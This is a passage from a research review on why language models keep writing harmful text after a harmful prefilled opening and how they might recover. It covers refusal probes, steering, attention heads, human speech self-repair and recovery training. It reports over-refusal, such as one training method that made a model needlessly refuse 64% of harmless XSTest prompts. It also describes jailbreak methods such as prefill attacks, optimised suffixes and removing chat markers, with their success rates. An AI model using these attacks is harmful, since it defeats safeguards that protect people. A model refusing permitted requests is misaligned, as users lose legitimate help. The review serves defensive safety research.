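The signal also has some influence on the outcome. With a weaker prefill, Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 41 of 70 harmful requests and complied with the other 29. The harm score predicted which ones it would refuse with an AUC of 0.63 to 0.72, depending on the layer, while the prompt's length and number of alarming words barely predicted refusal at all.

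The probe is less reliable on unfamiliar wording. Its average score was 0.97 for harmful requests from the test set it was trained on, but only 0.49 for the unsafe prompts in *XSTest*. Its position may also be a weakness. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026) found that changes to hidden states affected refusal most in the middle of the token sequence, and that the final position retained only part of this effect.

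### Restoring the signal in the reply

Kwon then added the harm signal back into the reply, where the prefill had taken effect. In the first attempt, Kwon replaced the whole hidden state at the start of the reply with the average from harmful prompts. Qwen2.5-1.5B refused nearly every time, but it did the same with the average from *harmless* prompts. Apparently, any replacement that large broke the continuation, and the model then defaulted to refusing.

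Kwon also tried a smaller change, adding only the direction that the probe associates with harm, at one middle layer. This brought refusal back to 48%, compared with an average of 14% for 24 random directions of the same size. The random results ranged from 0% to 60%, so at least one random direction worked better than the harm direction.

The effect depended on where in the reply Kwon added the signal. The test covered the prefill and the 18 tokens the model generated after it. Adding the signal throughout this span restored refusal to 41%, and adding it only over the first half restored it to 42%. Adding it only over the second half brought refusal to 6%, even at double strength.

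This "first half" consists of the prefill and roughly the first seven generated tokens. In a follow-up test, the signal restored refusal to 57% when applied to both, but to no more than 3% when it skipped the prefill. The effect also varied with the prefill's wording, with refusal restored to 86% after a one-word prefill and to no more than 12% after a long, explicit one. A spontaneous reversal has no prefill, so the corresponding place to intervene would be the words the model uses to change course, wherever they occur.

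The weak result for the second half doesn't show that a model can no longer recover later in a reply. Only about 11 tokens remained when the signal began, and Kwon counted only stock refusal phrases, so the model would usually have had to break off mid-sentence for a recovery to be counted.

### Transferring the refusal state

A stronger intervention used hidden states from the model's own refusals. Kwon averaged Qwen2.5-1.5B's hidden states over the first part of its replies, once when it was refusing normally and once when it was complying after a prefill. The difference between the two averages is a shift from complying to refusing:

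d = mean(h when refusing) − mean(h when complying)

Kwon calculated this shift from 260 requests and tested it on 100 others. Adding it over the first half of the reply restored refusal to 74%, while a random shift of the same size restored none. Adding it throughout the reply gave 78%. In Phi-3-mini, a Microsoft model, adding it over the first half gave 69%, compared with 2% for the random shift.

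The shift was also fairly selective. When Kwon applied it to harmless requests with the same prefill, refusals rose only from 12% to 18%. A general push towards refusal would have raised that rate much more.

The experiment shows that the model can still refuse after a harmful opening, but it doesn't show that the model has reassessed the request. One average comes from text that is already a refusal and the other from text that is already an answer, so the shift includes the difference in wording. Part of its effect may be to make the next words of a refusal more likely.

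### Cutting attention to the prefill

These interventions show how to restore refusal, but not how the prefill sustains the harmful answer. The model might keep drawing on the prefilled words through attention, or the prefill might determine the first generated token and have no further direct influence.

Kwon blocked all attention from the first few generated tokens to the prefill. This redistributed the attention weights over the remaining tokens. As a control, Kwon blocked attention to other prompt tokens that normally received about the same total weight as the prefill. Matching the weight was necessary because the prefill received only about 8% of the attention, while some formatting tokens received far more.

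| Change to Qwen2.5-1.5B | Refusals | Replies with harmful content |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 51% |
| Early attention to the prefill blocked | 24% | 18% |
| Attention to the prefill blocked throughout | 29% | 3% |
| Late attention to the prefill blocked | 4% | 53% |
| Early attention to other prompt tokens blocked | 1% | 50% |

The harmful-content test checks for instructions or procedures, so it misses some other kinds of harmful text. Even so, the drop from 51% to 18% is larger than the rise in refusals. Many replies no longer gave a coherent harmful answer but didn't give a stock refusal either.

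Blocking attention late in the reply had almost no effect. By then the model had written several words of the answer itself, and it could continue from those without the prefill. That would fit Lyu and colleagues' insertion experiments, in which a short harmful span outweighed the refusal before it.

This experiment examines how a harmful reply continues rather than how it starts. The hidden state of the last prefilled token determines the first generated token, and the block begins only after that, when the reply is already on a harmful course.

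### The same effect without safety training

The attention result has two possible explanations. The prefill might suppress a safety mechanism, which starts working again once the attention is blocked. Or the model might simply be continuing the text, as any next-token predictor would. Kwon distinguished between them by repeating the experiment on base models, which have no trained refusal to suppress.

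In the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, blocking early attention to the prefill cut harmful content from 64% to 25%, while the control left it at 64%. In the 7-billion-parameter base model, the rate fell from 68% to 30%, and to 66% with the control. The relative drop was similar in the two 1.5-billion-parameter models, at 65% in the chat version and 61% in the base version.

This is strong evidence for ordinary continuation, at least in these models. If the prefill worked mainly by suppressing a safety mechanism, blocking the prefill should have had much less effect in a model without one. This experiment on the model's internal workings also supports autoregressive consistency, which Lyu and colleagues gave as the explanation for persistence.

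Safety training does make some difference to what happens next. Kwon measured how much of the probability that the block removed from the harmful continuation went to tokens that begin a refusal:

concentration = (rise in refusal probability) / (fall in compliance probability)

In the chat model, 0.24 of the lost compliance probability went to refusal tokens, compared with 0.03 in the base model, an eightfold difference. The absolute gap is smaller because compliance probability fell by only 5.6 percentage points in the chat model but by 17 in the base model. Refusal tokens therefore gained about 1.3 points in the chat model and 0.5 in the base model, which indicates that a weak pull towards refusal remains after a harmful opening.

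The pull may also lead to something other than a refusal. In the 7-billion-parameter chat model, 24% of replies were still refusals after the prefill. Blocking early attention eliminated the harmful procedures that the test could detect, but it did not increase recognisable refusals, which made up 20% of replies.

Kwon also checked whether the safety-specific pull came from the MLPs. Changing only the information the MLPs received from the prefill lowered the probability of the harmful continuation by 21 points in the chat model and 25 in the base model, compared with 7 and 5 in the controls. The probability of refusal barely rose in either model. The MLPs help sustain the harmful text, but the source of the remaining pull is still unknown.

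### One direction or a distributed decision

Kwon concludes that no single direction controls the decision to refuse, which appears to contradict the 2024 finding. The evidence comes from the 70 harmful requests tested with the weaker prefill, where the model refused some and complied with others. Because every request was harmful, a direction that separated the two groups would represent the decision and not just the harmfulness of the prompt. The best direction obtained by subtracting averages had an AUC of 0.73, while a full linear probe reached about 0.85.

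That gap is weaker evidence than it seems, because a linear probe also uses a single direction. Its score rises and falls with w·h, which measures how far the hidden state extends along w. The comparison shows only that subtracting averages did not find the best direction, a known weakness of this simple method, and not that the decision needs several directions. The sample is also small, and in SmolLM2, a model from another developer, subtracting averages did slightly better than the full probe.

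The transferred refusal state supports the same conclusion. The shift was a single vector, added to the hidden states much as Arditi and colleagues added r, although Kwon presents its success as evidence that the full state works where a single direction fails. The harm direction may have worked less well because it captures what the request is about, whereas the shift captures the difference between refusing and complying.

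There is better evidence that many components contribute to refusal. Kwon switched off each of Qwen2.5-1.5B's 336 attention heads in turn, and the model still refused every harmful request. Switching off all the heads in one middle layer also made no difference. Removing attention from the first layer stopped the refusals, but only because the output turned into gibberish. These findings are compatible with the 2024 result, because many heads can contribute to a signal that lies along one direction.

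In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) calculated separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal and non-compliance, including declining dangerous requests, asking for missing information and explaining that the model lacks an ability. The directions were clearly different, with a typical cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

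Adding any of these directions nevertheless raised refusals of harmful and harmless requests together, and the choice of direction mainly changed the style of the refusal. Removing the safety direction largely eliminated safety refusals, but the models still declined about 30% to 50% of the requests that were incomplete or beyond their abilities. Adding a single direction can therefore be enough to increase refusal, even if that direction doesn't contain everything that produces it.

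### Safety heads and continuation heads

If a model's tendency to continue the text competes with its tendency to refuse, some attention heads might contribute more to one than to the other. In *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for such heads in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

The researchers used two versions of each harmful prompt. In one, the user's message ended with a phrase that begins an answer, and the model usually refused. In the other, the phrase came just after the user's message, where it acted as a prefill, and more attacks succeeded. The researchers swapped the output of one attention head at a time between the two versions and used KL divergence to measure how much the model's predictions changed. They then switched off each of the ten highest-ranked heads individually. They called a head a safety head if attacks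 succeeded more often without it, and a continuation head if attacks succeeded less often.

As written, the ranking formula gives the highest score to a head whose replacement changes nothing, which is the opposite of what the researchers intended. This may be a mistake in the description. The later experiments, which changed the selected heads and measured the replies, are more important evidence.

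The table gives attack success rates for Llama 2 on three sets of harmful requests, with three heads changed at a time.

| Change | AdvBench | JailbreakBench | MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0% | 26% | 58% |
| Safety heads off | 34.0% | 38% | 75% |
| Safety heads at 5 times normal strength | 4.4% | 16% | 16% |
| Continuation heads off | 11.2% | 20% | 44% |
| Continuation heads at 5 times normal strength | 64.2% | 63% | 92% |
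| Random heads off | 15.6% | 25% | 58% |

The results for switching heads off partly follow from how the researchers chose the labels. Strengthening the heads is a more independent test, and in both groups it had the opposite effect from switching them off, as the theory predicts. But running a head at five times its normal strength may push the model into states it never reaches by itself. Most successful attacks still worked with the three continuation heads switched off, so under normal conditions these heads account for only a small part of the attack's success.

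Kwon's finding that no single head mattered does not contradict this. Kwon switched off heads without a prefill, when the model was refusing every request. Deng and colleagues switched off heads while the model was under attack, when the outcome was less certain and a small change could alter it. The two studies also used different models.

Safety heads had different roles in the two models. When Deng and colleagues asked Llama 2 whether requests were harmful, it correctly identified 89.0% of the harmful ones, but only 51.5% with its safety heads switched off. In Qwen the figure was 97.1% either way. They conclude that Llama's safety heads help identify harm, while Qwen's help carry out the refusal. If so, a model could stop refusing partway through a reply while its representation of harm stayed intact.

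### Head Competition Steering

Deng and colleagues turned this competition into a method for making replies safer, which they call Head Competition Steering. At every token, the model runs three times: once normally, once with its safety heads strengthened and once with its continuation heads strengthened. The software then combines the logits z from the three runs:

z = z_normal + α × (z_safety − z_continuation)

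Here α sets the strength of the correction. Suppose the token that continues a harmful answer leads the token that starts a refusal by 2 in the normal run, by 1 with stronger safety heads and by 3 with stronger continuation heads. With α = 2, the lead becomes 2 + 2 × (1 − 3) = −2, so the refusal token is ahead. Because the method uses greedy decoding, the model picks that token and the reply turns to a refusal.

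Running the model three times for each token takes a lot of computation, so the researchers also trained a copy of each model to imitate the steered version using only one run per token.

| Model and method | Attack success, JailbreakBench | Attack success, MaliciousInstruct | Instruction-following score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, unmodified | 26% | 58% | 31.6% |
| Llama 2, steered with random heads | 24% | 53% | 28.8% |
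| Llama 2, steered | 11% | 10% | 29.8% |
| Llama 2, trained copy | 9% | 12% | 31.4% |
| Qwen2.5, unmodified | 36% | 68% | 72.5% |
| Qwen2.5, steered with random heads | 30% | 67% | 65.1% |
| Qwen2.5, steered | 9% | 7% | 61.6% |
| Qwen2.5, trained copy | 8% | 5% | 71.9% |

The comparison with random heads is convincing evidence that the choice of heads matters for safety. It also suggests that most of the damage to Qwen's instruction-following comes from the steering procedure itself, since steering random heads caused about two-thirds of the loss. The trained copy avoided nearly all of this loss.

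The safety results are probably somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose α using the same two test sets. For Qwen on JailbreakBench, attack success varied from 9% to 18% depending on α. Ordinary fine-tuning did about as well as steering on Llama 2, with rates of 8% and 10%, although it reduced the instruction-following score more. Deng and colleagues did not report how often the steered models refused harmless requests.

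Every reply stopped at 32 tokens, which is the biggest limitation for studying reversals. A reply that refused for two sentences and then complied would have counted as safe. The experiments show that steering can help a model turn away from a supplied harmful opening, but they don't show that it would prevent a late reversal.

### Changes of course without a prefill

Reasoning models provide some evidence that doesn't depend on a supplied opening. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to predict refusal and applied it to each token of the models' reasoning. In several models with weak safety training, the refusal score rose as the model reasoned about a harmful request and stayed high until the last few tokens before the final reply, where it dropped sharply.

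Something in the reasoning text seems to contribute to the drop. The markers that end the reasoning are nearly the same in every reply, yet Yin and colleagues did not see the drop with harmless requests, and models with stronger safety training showed little or none. When the researchers cut the reasoning short, the drop was smaller and the models refused more often.

The researchers traced much of the drop to a small number of attention heads. When they switched off the 3% of heads that most strongly reduced the refusal score, attack success fell below 10%. It had been 31% and 32% on JailbreakBench for two of the models. This is closer to a natural failure than a prefill experiment is, because the model wrote the text before the drop, but it is not necessarily a reversal partway through a reply.

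Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes the opposite change, from compliance to refusal. A disguised request led Claude 3.5 Haiku to start giving dangerous instructions. The researchers traced which internal features (patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable concepts) influenced each word. Features that promote grammar and consistency kept the harmful sentence going even after the model had detected that it should refuse. It refused only after completing that sentence, and began the next one with "However".

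This is a single example, and Anthropic notes that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation. But the model recovered after writing the harmful text itself, which suggests that Kwon's 18-token replies may be too short to show a later return to refusal. The example also fits the earlier suggestion that pivots are more likely at the start of a sentence.

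## How people interrupt and correct their own speech

People often notice a mistake in their own speech, stop, and correct it. The closest equivalent in a language model is starting to write harmful text and then switching to a safe answer. Research on speech treats detecting a mistake, stopping, and correcting it as separate steps, and a model could fail at any of them. The comparison is most useful for detection, because models often detect an error in their own text but don't correct it.

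### A slip and its correction

Suppose someone giving directions says, "Turn left at the, uh, turn right at the bank." The error is "left". The speaker says two more words before stopping, then says "uh", which linguists call an editing term. The speaker then goes back to "turn" and replaces "left" with "right".

Levelt (1983), in *Monitoring and self-repair in speech*, analysed 959 repairs by 53 Dutch speakers describing patterns of coloured dots. About 42% corrected an error, such as a wrong colour name. Another 30% reworded something that was correct but vague or ambiguous, and 25% were hesitations or repetitions that changed nothing.

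Levelt proposed that speakers stop as soon as they detect a problem. In a quarter of the repairs, though, the speaker went on for at least one more syllable. These speakers may have noticed the problem late, which would fit the proposal, or noticed it at once and finished the phrase anyway. If they were finishing phrases, late interruptions should fall at the end of a phrase more often than immediate ones. They fell there less often (66% compared with 74%), which suggests that the speakers noticed the problem late.

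Levelt concluded that speakers stop promptly when they notice a problem, but are better at noticing problems towards the end of a phrase. Speakers' corrections of wrong colour names support this. They corrected 46% of the 472 errors overall, but the rate rose from about 15% in the middle of a phrase to 57% at the end.

Speakers stopped at once except to finish words that were correct. They broke off mid-word in 28% of error corrections but only 10% of rewordings. Levelt's explanation is that cutting a word short signals to the listener that the word is wrong.

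### The perceptual loop

According to Levelt's perceptual loop theory, people check their own speech with the same comprehension system they use to understand others. A speaker forms a message, turns it into a plan for the sounds (inner speech), and then says it aloud. The comprehension system can examine both the inner speech and the spoken words. A monitor compares the meaning recovered by this system with the intended message, and also checks for slips in grammar or pronunciation. If the mismatch is large enough, the speaker notices it and can stop.

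The inner loop would explain hesitations such as "then right, uh, grey", where the speaker seems to have caught a problem before saying anything wrong. The outer loop would catch errors already spoken.

The main alternative was a monitor inside the production system that checks each word as the speaker selects it. Levelt argued that such a monitor should catch a wrong word immediately, whereas speakers often notice it several words later. He did not consider this evidence decisive.

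### Corrections that come too quickly

*Theories of monitoring and the timing of repairs in spontaneous speech* (Blackmer and Mitton, 1991) reports the timing of 1,525 repairs by 61 callers to a radio talk show. Many corrections began sooner after the speaker stopped than any existing theory predicted. Blackmer and Mitton concluded that people can plan a correction while they are still talking, whereas Levelt had assumed that they start preparing it only once they stop.

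Hartsuiker and Kolk (2001), in *Error Monitoring in Speech Production*, built a computer model of the perceptual loop in which speakers stop and plan the correction at the same time. The model allows 150 milliseconds for stopping. If planning takes 200 milliseconds, a speaker who starts planning only after stopping will be silent for 200 milliseconds, but one who does both at once will be silent for 50. If planning takes 150 milliseconds or less, the speaker who does both at once won't pause. With parallel planning and an inner loop, the model fitted the measured times, including the shorter pauses in faster speech.

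Later timing experiments supported the theory that speakers catch some errors before saying them and others afterwards, but raised new problems for it. In Nooteboom and Quené's *Testing a Theory of Repairing Segmental Speech Errors*, 230 Dutch speakers said pairs of words chosen to provoke swapped consonants. The time from error to interruption had two peaks, with a dividing line at 432 milliseconds, which fits two stages of detection. But the stages were about 500 milliseconds apart, while Hartsuiker and Kolk's model predicted about 200.

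Nooteboom and Quené (2019), in *Temporal aspects of self-monitoring for speech errors*, also found that speakers usually say at least part of an error even when they catch it early, as in "b.. good beer". This happens because stopping takes longer than starting the word. Some interruptions came more than a second after an error that the speaker had probably detected in inner speech. Speakers may wait to stop until they have a correction ready, which would also explain why so many corrections followed with no pause. Both findings conflict with Levelt's rule that speakers stop as soon as they detect a problem.

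Speakers detected their errors about as well when they couldn't hear themselves, even after they had started speaking. The outer loop therefore can't depend on hearing, at least for slips of sound. The result may not apply to wrong words or to statements the speaker regrets, and only eight of Levelt's 959 repairs corrected a slip of sound.

Nooteboom and Quené favour a conflict-based theory developed by Nozari, Dell and Schwartz. In this theory, several candidates are active at once when someone prepares a word, and strong competition between them signals a likely error, so detecting it doesn't require the comprehension system. Nozari and colleagues found that how well people with aphasia caught their own errors was related to how well they produced speech, not how well they understood it. Nooteboom and Quené add that a losing candidate can supply the correction, so it may be available almost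 immediately.

### Detection in a language model

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) use "self-repair" to mean that later components of a model partly compensate when researchers switch off an attention head. This is unrelated to a model correcting its own text, but it might help explain why Kwon could switch off any single head without stopping refusals.

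Ordinary decoding has no separate monitor that checks the reply and can halt it, but the model's hidden states may contain information that such a monitor could use. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* with Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. Gemma answered 7,227 trivia questions by greedy decoding and got 75.5% right. The researchers then showed it each answer and asked whether that answer was correct. Gemma accepted 98% of its correct answers, but also 68% of its wrong ones.

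A probe of the hidden state just after the answer predicted which wrong answers Gemma would reject, with an AUC of 0.958. The best prediction from its stated confidence and token probabilities reached 0.715. The hidden state came before the request to check the answer, so the model had already evaluated the answer in some way. This resembles the earlier finding that a model can represent a request as harmful and still comply.

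The experiment also gives a rough test of the two theories of speech monitoring. If Gemma detected errors through competition between possible tokens, it should have rejected wrong answers more often when their tokens had low probabilities. But among wrong answers, token probabilities predicted rejection no better than chance (AUC 0.481). Levelt's idea that people check speech after producing it better fits a signal that appears once the answer is complete. However, token probability only approximates competition, and Gemma's task involved facts, not harmful text.

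Levelt's monitor also needs an intended message to compare with the speech. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found something like an intended message in Llama 3.1 70B. When told to think of a food and describe it, the chat model mostly settled on one before writing its first token, whereas the base model's choices varied much more.

The researchers then prefilled the answer with text about a different topic and told the model to report any prefill. To decide, the model compared the text with the topic represented at the user's tokens. Replacing that representation with one that matched the prefill largely eliminated the reports in all five subject areas tested. The replacement worked even when made after the answer was finished, so the model apparently made the comparison only when it had to report on the prefill. In Levelt's theory, by contrast, a speaker can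 make this comparison while talking.

### Interruption and repair in a language model

A model can't pause to prepare a correction, because every step either adds a token or ends the reply. The nearest equivalent to an interruption is a token that changes the reply's direction, such as "Wait" or "However".

In Levelt's data, editing terms gave listeners useful information about the problem. Speakers mostly used "no" and "sorry" for errors, and never used the Dutch word for "thus" when correcting one. In a model's reply, "however" is less informative because it can introduce either a return to refusal or a turn to the harmful answer.

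A person can't take back spoken words, just as a model can't delete tokens in ordinary decoding. But the speaker still has the intended message to work from, and a listener who hears "left, I mean right" understands that "right" replaces "left". A model's error, by contrast, makes more text of the same kind more likely, as in Lyu and colleagues' insertion experiments.

People and models also learn from different examples. Levelt's speakers made about one repair for every three patterns they described, so anyone learning a language hears plenty of repairs. Supervised fine-tuning mostly uses polished text. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) searched training datasets for words that often mark a correction, such as "Wait", "But" and "Hmm". In five datasets for models that do not reason before answering, the typical example contained none. In two large datasets of reasoning traces, the typical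 example contained 30 such words in one and 170 in the other.

### Do models overlook their own errors?

Tsui placed the same mistake either in the user's message or in the model's own reply and counted how often the model still reached the right answer. The "blind spot" is the proportion of accuracy lost when the error is in the model's own reply:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

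A model's blind spot is the percentage by which its accuracy drops when the mistake is its own rather than a user's. If a model reached the right answer 80% of the time after a user's mistake and 28% of the time after its own, its blind spot would be 65%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning, and Claude Sonnet 4's was 41.4%. Lack of knowledge does not explain the gap, because the models could often correct the same mistake in a user's message. Reasoning models had a small blind spot or none.

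Adding "Wait" after the mistake reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%. Human speakers use editing terms such as "uh" because of a problem, but here the researcher supplied the word and the correction followed. "Wait" in a model's reply therefore doesn't prove that the model had already detected an error.

Tsui inserted the errors in the main test, so the blind spot is probably much smaller for mistakes that models make themselves. When Tsui presented the models' own uncorrected errors as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They may have been able to catch more, since the test cannot show whether they missed the rest because they lacked the necessary knowledge.

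The comparison is also confounded, because a model responding to a user's mistake starts a new reply, while a model correcting its own mistake has to change direction partway through one. A model's tendency to stay consistent with text it has already generated could alone produce much of the difference.

In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) reduced this problem by always asking the model to check its work in a new message. They inserted a wrong claim into the model's reasoning, and in some conditions repeated it word for word, labelled as a user's message, a tool's output or a stored memory. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, at least one of these labels significantly increased how often the model explicitly rejected the claim.

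For Qwen2.5-72B on arithmetic, the rate rose from 16.7% to 70% when the claim appeared as a memory. Repeating the claim inside the model's own reasoning added only 6.7 percentage points, so the extra copy was not the main cause. Setting the claim off with brackets or tags, without attributing it to anyone, added as much as 23.3 points. So about 30 of the 53 points gained seem to come from the source label, and the rest from making the claim stand out.

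These figures measure whether a model points out a mistake, not whether it avoids the consequences. Chen and colleagues found that final answers changed little, because the models often worked out the right result without mentioning the wrong claim. If a model giving a harmful reply returned to safe text without comment, that would still count as recovery. Each result also comes from only 30 problems, chosen because the model had failed to correct itself on them.

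A separate test, on problems that Qwen normally solved, comes closer to measuring persistence. When a wrong claim was placed in its own reasoning, the model adopted it about 83% of the time, compared with at most 3.3% when the same claim came from an outside source.

People also correct their own words and other people's differently, but they do so because they have different information. Upadhye, Li and Futrell (2025), in *SPACER*, showed readers sentences from recorded conversations with the speakers' corrections removed. Readers changed a word in only 45% of their responses to sentences that the speakers had corrected. A speaker who says "heat" but means "cold" knows which word was intended, while a reader has to infer it from the context. Tsui gave the models the same question and the same mistake in both conditions, so their information did not differ in this way.

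### Noticing an error and correcting it

A language model that detects few of its own errors can still correct errors at a relatively high rate. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) measured detection and correction separately in older models. Claude detected only 10% of its errors and GPT-3.5 detected 82%, yet both corrected errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times DeepSeek's rate.

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, found a similar separation between noticing inserted text and turning back from it. They inserted text that contradicted Claude Opus 4.5's usual preferences on harmless questions. In 32% to 40% of trials, the model either identified the text as not its own but stuck with it, or returned to its usual preference without identifying the text. An unfamiliar style mainly affected whether the model identified the text, while a conflict with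 its preferences mainly affected whether it turned back. A model might therefore recover from harmful text without recognising that someone else wrote it.

### Experiments the comparison suggests

Levelt's method for separating late detection from late stopping could be applied to harmful replies. Researchers could end an inserted harmful passage at different distances from the end of a sentence, then track the model's internal harm signal and when the model returns to safe text. If the signal rose only near the end of the sentence, the model would be detecting the harm late, much as Levelt's speakers noticed their errors late. If the signal was strong throughout but the model recovered only in the next sentence, the delay would be in stopping. Anthropic's example from Claude 3.5 Haiku, which finished a harmful sentence before refusing, points to a delay in stopping.

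Another experiment could test whether surprise helps a model recover. Asvin G. and Lindsey found that Llama's hidden states track how unexpected the latest token was, and that strengthening this signal made the model less certain about the next token. The surprise of a token with probability p is −ln p, so a pivot with a 0.1% chance has a surprise of 6.9, compared with 0.7 for a token with a 50% chance. If surprise makes the model less likely to continue in its new direction, recovery should be more common after an unlikely pivot than after one that was the most probable token. Reversals under greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, would then be especially hard to recover from.

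Tsui's comparison also needs repeating with harmful text, since the existing tests used mainly arithmetic, logic and factual questions. Researchers could ask the model, in a new message each time, to judge the same harmful passage once as its own unfinished reply and once as someone else's. If it judged the passage harmful only when it was attributed to someone else, the attribution would be affecting its judgement. If it judged the passage harmful in both cases but still continued it when left to finish the reply, it would be failing to act on that judgement.

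## Training models to recover from harmful text

Developers can teach a model to turn back from harmful text by training it on replies that do so. A few hundred examples can make attacks succeed much less often when harmful text appears in the same place as in training, but the model recovers less reliably when the text appears elsewhere. Some methods also make the model refuse many harmless requests. None of the studies below measured how often a trained model abandons a refusal without outside interference, so it is uncertain how well this training prevents spontaneous reversals.

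### Recovery examples

To create recovery examples, Qi and colleagues put the start of a harmful answer between a harmful request and its refusal. In one example, the reply begins with a few words of bomb-making instructions, breaks off and continues with "I cannot fulfill your request". For a request x, a harmful answer h and a refusal r, the loss is:

−log P(r | x, h₁ … hₖ)

The loss excludes the k harmful tokens in the input, so the model learns to write the refusal but not the harmful text before it. In half the examples k is zero, which gives an ordinary refusal, and in the other half k is a random number from 1 to 100.

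Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 harmful requests in this way. To preserve the model's other abilities, they also trained it on harmless instructions paired with its original answers, and gave these examples 80% of the weight in the loss. The table shows attack success rates before and after this training.

| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill of 5 harmful tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
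| Prefill of 40 harmful tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised suffix, Qi and colleagues' 330 instructions | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Optimised suffix, AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied decoding settings, the same 330 instructions | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varied decoding settings, MaliciousInstruct | 84.3% | 1.0% |

The prefill tests closely resembled the training, which used harmful openings of up to 100 tokens. The other attacks put no harmful text in the reply. In one, the attacker adds an optimised suffix, a string found by computer search, to the request. The success rate of this attack on the 330 instructions only halved.

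Suffixes and unusual decoding settings mostly work by changing a reply's first few tokens. The model's improved resistance to them could come from better recovery or from the ordinary refusals that made up half the safety data. Qi and colleagues' main comparison can't separate these explanations because it doesn't include a model trained on ordinary refusals alone.

The training reduced the model's abilities only slightly. Its score for following general instructions fell from 51.8 to 49.5, and its scores on five tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming changed by at most 1.3 points. The main results don't include a test of over-refusal. Fine-tuning the model on harmful data still removed its safety training.

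### Refusal after every token

*Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* (Yuan, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) counted where refusals appear in replies to six kinds of attack. Of the 480 refusals in Llama 3 8B's replies, 478 appeared within the first five tokens. For Llama 3 70B, the figure was 441 of 443. These models could evidently refuse at the start of a reply but almost never did so later.

A recovery example like those above trains the switch to a refusal at only one point in the harmful answer. Yuan and colleagues' method, Decoupled Refusal Training, adds a second term that trains it at every point:

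loss = −log P(r | x, h₁ … hₖ) − Σₜ log P("sorry" | x, h₁ … hₜ₋₁)

The sum covers every position t in the harmful answer. At each one, it rewards the model for giving "sorry" a high probability as the next token. A 200-token answer therefore trains the model to say "sorry" at 200 positions, the first of which comes before any harmful text. As before, the model doesn't learn to write the harmful tokens.

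The researchers trained the base version of Llama 3 70B on 60,000 ordinary instructions and 3,000 harmful requests. They also trained versions with only one of the two terms. The table compares attack success rates for two of the six attacks. One hides the request in a code-completion task, so the harmful content emerges partway through the code. The other removes the chat markers, so the model treats the request as ordinary text to continue.

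| Safety training | Code completion | Chat markers removed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 86.0% | 95.0% |
| Recovery examples | 88.0% | 25.0% |
| "Sorry" at every position | 28.0% | 5.0% |
| Both | 21.5% | 4.0% |

Recovery examples helped when the harmful answer was ordinary prose, as in training, but not when it was inside code. Training the switch at every position transferred much better to code. The harmful answers in the training data alone can't explain this improvement, because code-completion attacks still succeeded 87.5% of the time after direct preference optimization on the same safe and harmful answers.

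Across all six attacks, the full method reduced the average success rate from 70.6% to 8.8%. The model's average score on three tests of ability fell only slightly, from 81.9 to 81.4. When Yuan and colleagues applied the method to the version of Llama 3 70B that Meta had already trained for safety, attack success fell from 34.9% to 2.2%, and the average ability score fell from 89.3 to 87.0.

The larger drawback was over-refusal. On *XSTest*, the base model with ordinary safety training needlessly refused 18.8% of requests, while the model with Decoupled Refusal Training refused 64.0%. Adding 200 *XSTest* examples to the training data lowered this to 18.0% but raised attack success to 13.2%. The 18.0% figure comes from the remaining *XSTest* prompts, which closely resemble those 200, so over-refusal could be higher on less familiar requests.

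The repeated apology in training data may be part of the reason models refuse harmless requests. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) split each refusal in a training set into a stock statement of refusal and an explanation of what was wrong with the request. Llama 3.1 8B answered 39% of *XSTest*'s harmless prompts after training on both parts and 71% after training on explanations alone. Its compliance with harmful requests stayed at 2% on AdvBench and rose from 2% to 6% on MaliciousInstruct.

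Kim and Kim argue that repeating a stock statement after many different requests teaches the model to link refusal to alarming words instead of the request's meaning. Moving the statement to the end of the refusal also reduced the problem, and the model answered 60% of harmless prompts. Decoupled Refusal Training teaches the same word after every harmful token, so it could strengthen the link between refusal and alarming words, but neither study tested that. Recovery examples that explain the danger without a stock apology might work better. Researchers would then need a judge that reads the content, because a search for refusal phrases would miss many recoveries.

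Yuan and colleagues also ran a test that resembles the start of a mid-reply reversal. They prefilled each reply with a refusal followed by an offer to answer anyway, and the trained model continued safely on every request. The prefill contained no harmful content, so this is encouraging evidence that the training can keep a model from starting to write it after such an offer. However, every reply had the same prefill, and they don't say how often a model without the training would have failed.

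### Training from the worst insertion point

Lyu and colleagues trained models on the same kind of partial reply as in their insertion experiments, with a harmful span placed after part of a refusal. Instead of picking one insertion point at random, their method searches for the one where the current model most strongly favours harm. For each training example, it works as follows:

1. Take the first 50 tokens of a harmful answer. Choose 32 random positions in the matching refusal, and at each one cut the refusal off and add the harmful tokens.
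2. For each of the 32 partial replies, calculate H, the average log-probability per token of the next part of the harmful answer. Then calculate the same average for four stock refusal openings, and call the highest one R.
3. Select the partial reply with the largest Φ = H − R.
4. Train the model to write the full refusal from that point, by minimising −log P(r | x, selected partial reply).

Suppose that at one position the harmful continuation has an average log-probability of −0.5 and the best refusal has −2.0, so Φ, the difference, is 1.5. At another position the values are −1.0 and −1.2, so Φ is 0.2. The method trains on the first position, where recovery is less likely. It has to repeat the search throughout training because each update changes the model. With five possible continuations at each of 32 positions, it needs 160 scores per example.

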